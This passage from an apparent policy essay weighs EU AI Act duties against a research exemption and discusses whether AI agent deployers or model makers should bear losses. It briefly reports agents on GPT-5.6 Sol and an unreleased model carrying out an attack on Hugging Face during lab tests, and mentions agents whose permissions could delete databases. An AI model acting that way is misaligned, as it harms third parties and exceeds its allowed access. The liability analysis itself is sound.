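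The Commission's case looks stronger for models that were already on sale. According to the attorneys general's letter, the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and "an unreleased model", which suggests that Sol had been released. If Sol was available in the EU, OpenAI already had a duty to assess and reduce its systemic risks, and would find it harder to argue that every later test of Sol was exempt. Stanciuc notes that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That theory would cover unreleased models too, but it seems to conflict more directly with the exemption.

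If the exemption does cover these incidents, EU law will impose strict duties once a model is released but weaker ones while the laboratory tests it with its safeguards off. Legislators could close this gap by requiring containment and incident reporting for tests of the most capable models, without regulating the rest of the research.

### Deployers or makers

In the laboratory incidents, the model's maker usually also ran the agent or had hired the company that ran it. Deciding who should bear the loss is harder when one company's agent runs on another company's model.

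The case for holding deployers responsible is strong because they choose the task, the permissions and the checks. The maker of a general-purpose model can't know that a retailer has an unusual rule on final-sale items, or that a token for managing web domains can also delete a database. The deployer also gains from the agent's work and is the company its customers know. If makers had to pay for every deployer's mistakes, careful deployers would pay higher prices to cover careless ones.

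The argument for holding makers responsible is that some faults are beyond a deployer's control. Most deployers can't inspect or retrain the model, and may not learn of a weakness until it costs them money. The maker can see problems across many customers and fix them once. Suppose a new version misreads final-sale rules at 300 retailers and each loses $10,350, or about $3.1 million in total. Suppose also that each retailer could have caught the fault with $4,000 of tests, or $1.2 million in total, while the maker could have caught it for $200,000. It then makes more sense to give the maker an incentive to catch it. A contract that leaves every loss with the customer removes much of that incentive.

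Which side is right depends largely on whether failures come from the model or from the deployer's set-up. Investigators could test this by taking a sample of serious failures and rerunning each task with a different model in the same set-up, and with the same model in other companies' set-ups. Failures that recur with the same model at other companies would support more responsibility for makers. Failures that occur only under one company's permissions and instructions, whichever model it uses, would support leaving the loss with deployers. If most failures need both a weak model and a careless set-up, courts should divide the loss.

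Such a study would need the deployer's logs and the exact version of the model, which the maker may have retired. Lawmakers could require deployers to keep the logs and makers to keep the model after a serious incident. The study would also have to measure what prevention costs each side, because containing a model's fault can be cheaper for the deployer than fixing it is for the maker. For example, a $50 limit on unsupervised refunds may cost a retailer less than it would cost the maker to get the model to interpret the retailer's returns policy perfectly.

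An injured customer should not have to wait while the deployer and the maker argue over who is at fault. Moffatt could claim from the airline he had dealt with, without finding out who had built its chatbot. With most agents, the deployer should likewise compensate the customer, then recover from the maker whatever share of the loss came from a fault that reasonable testing would not have found. This works only if the maker's contract does not rule out such a claim and the deployer has enough money or insurance to pay the customer.
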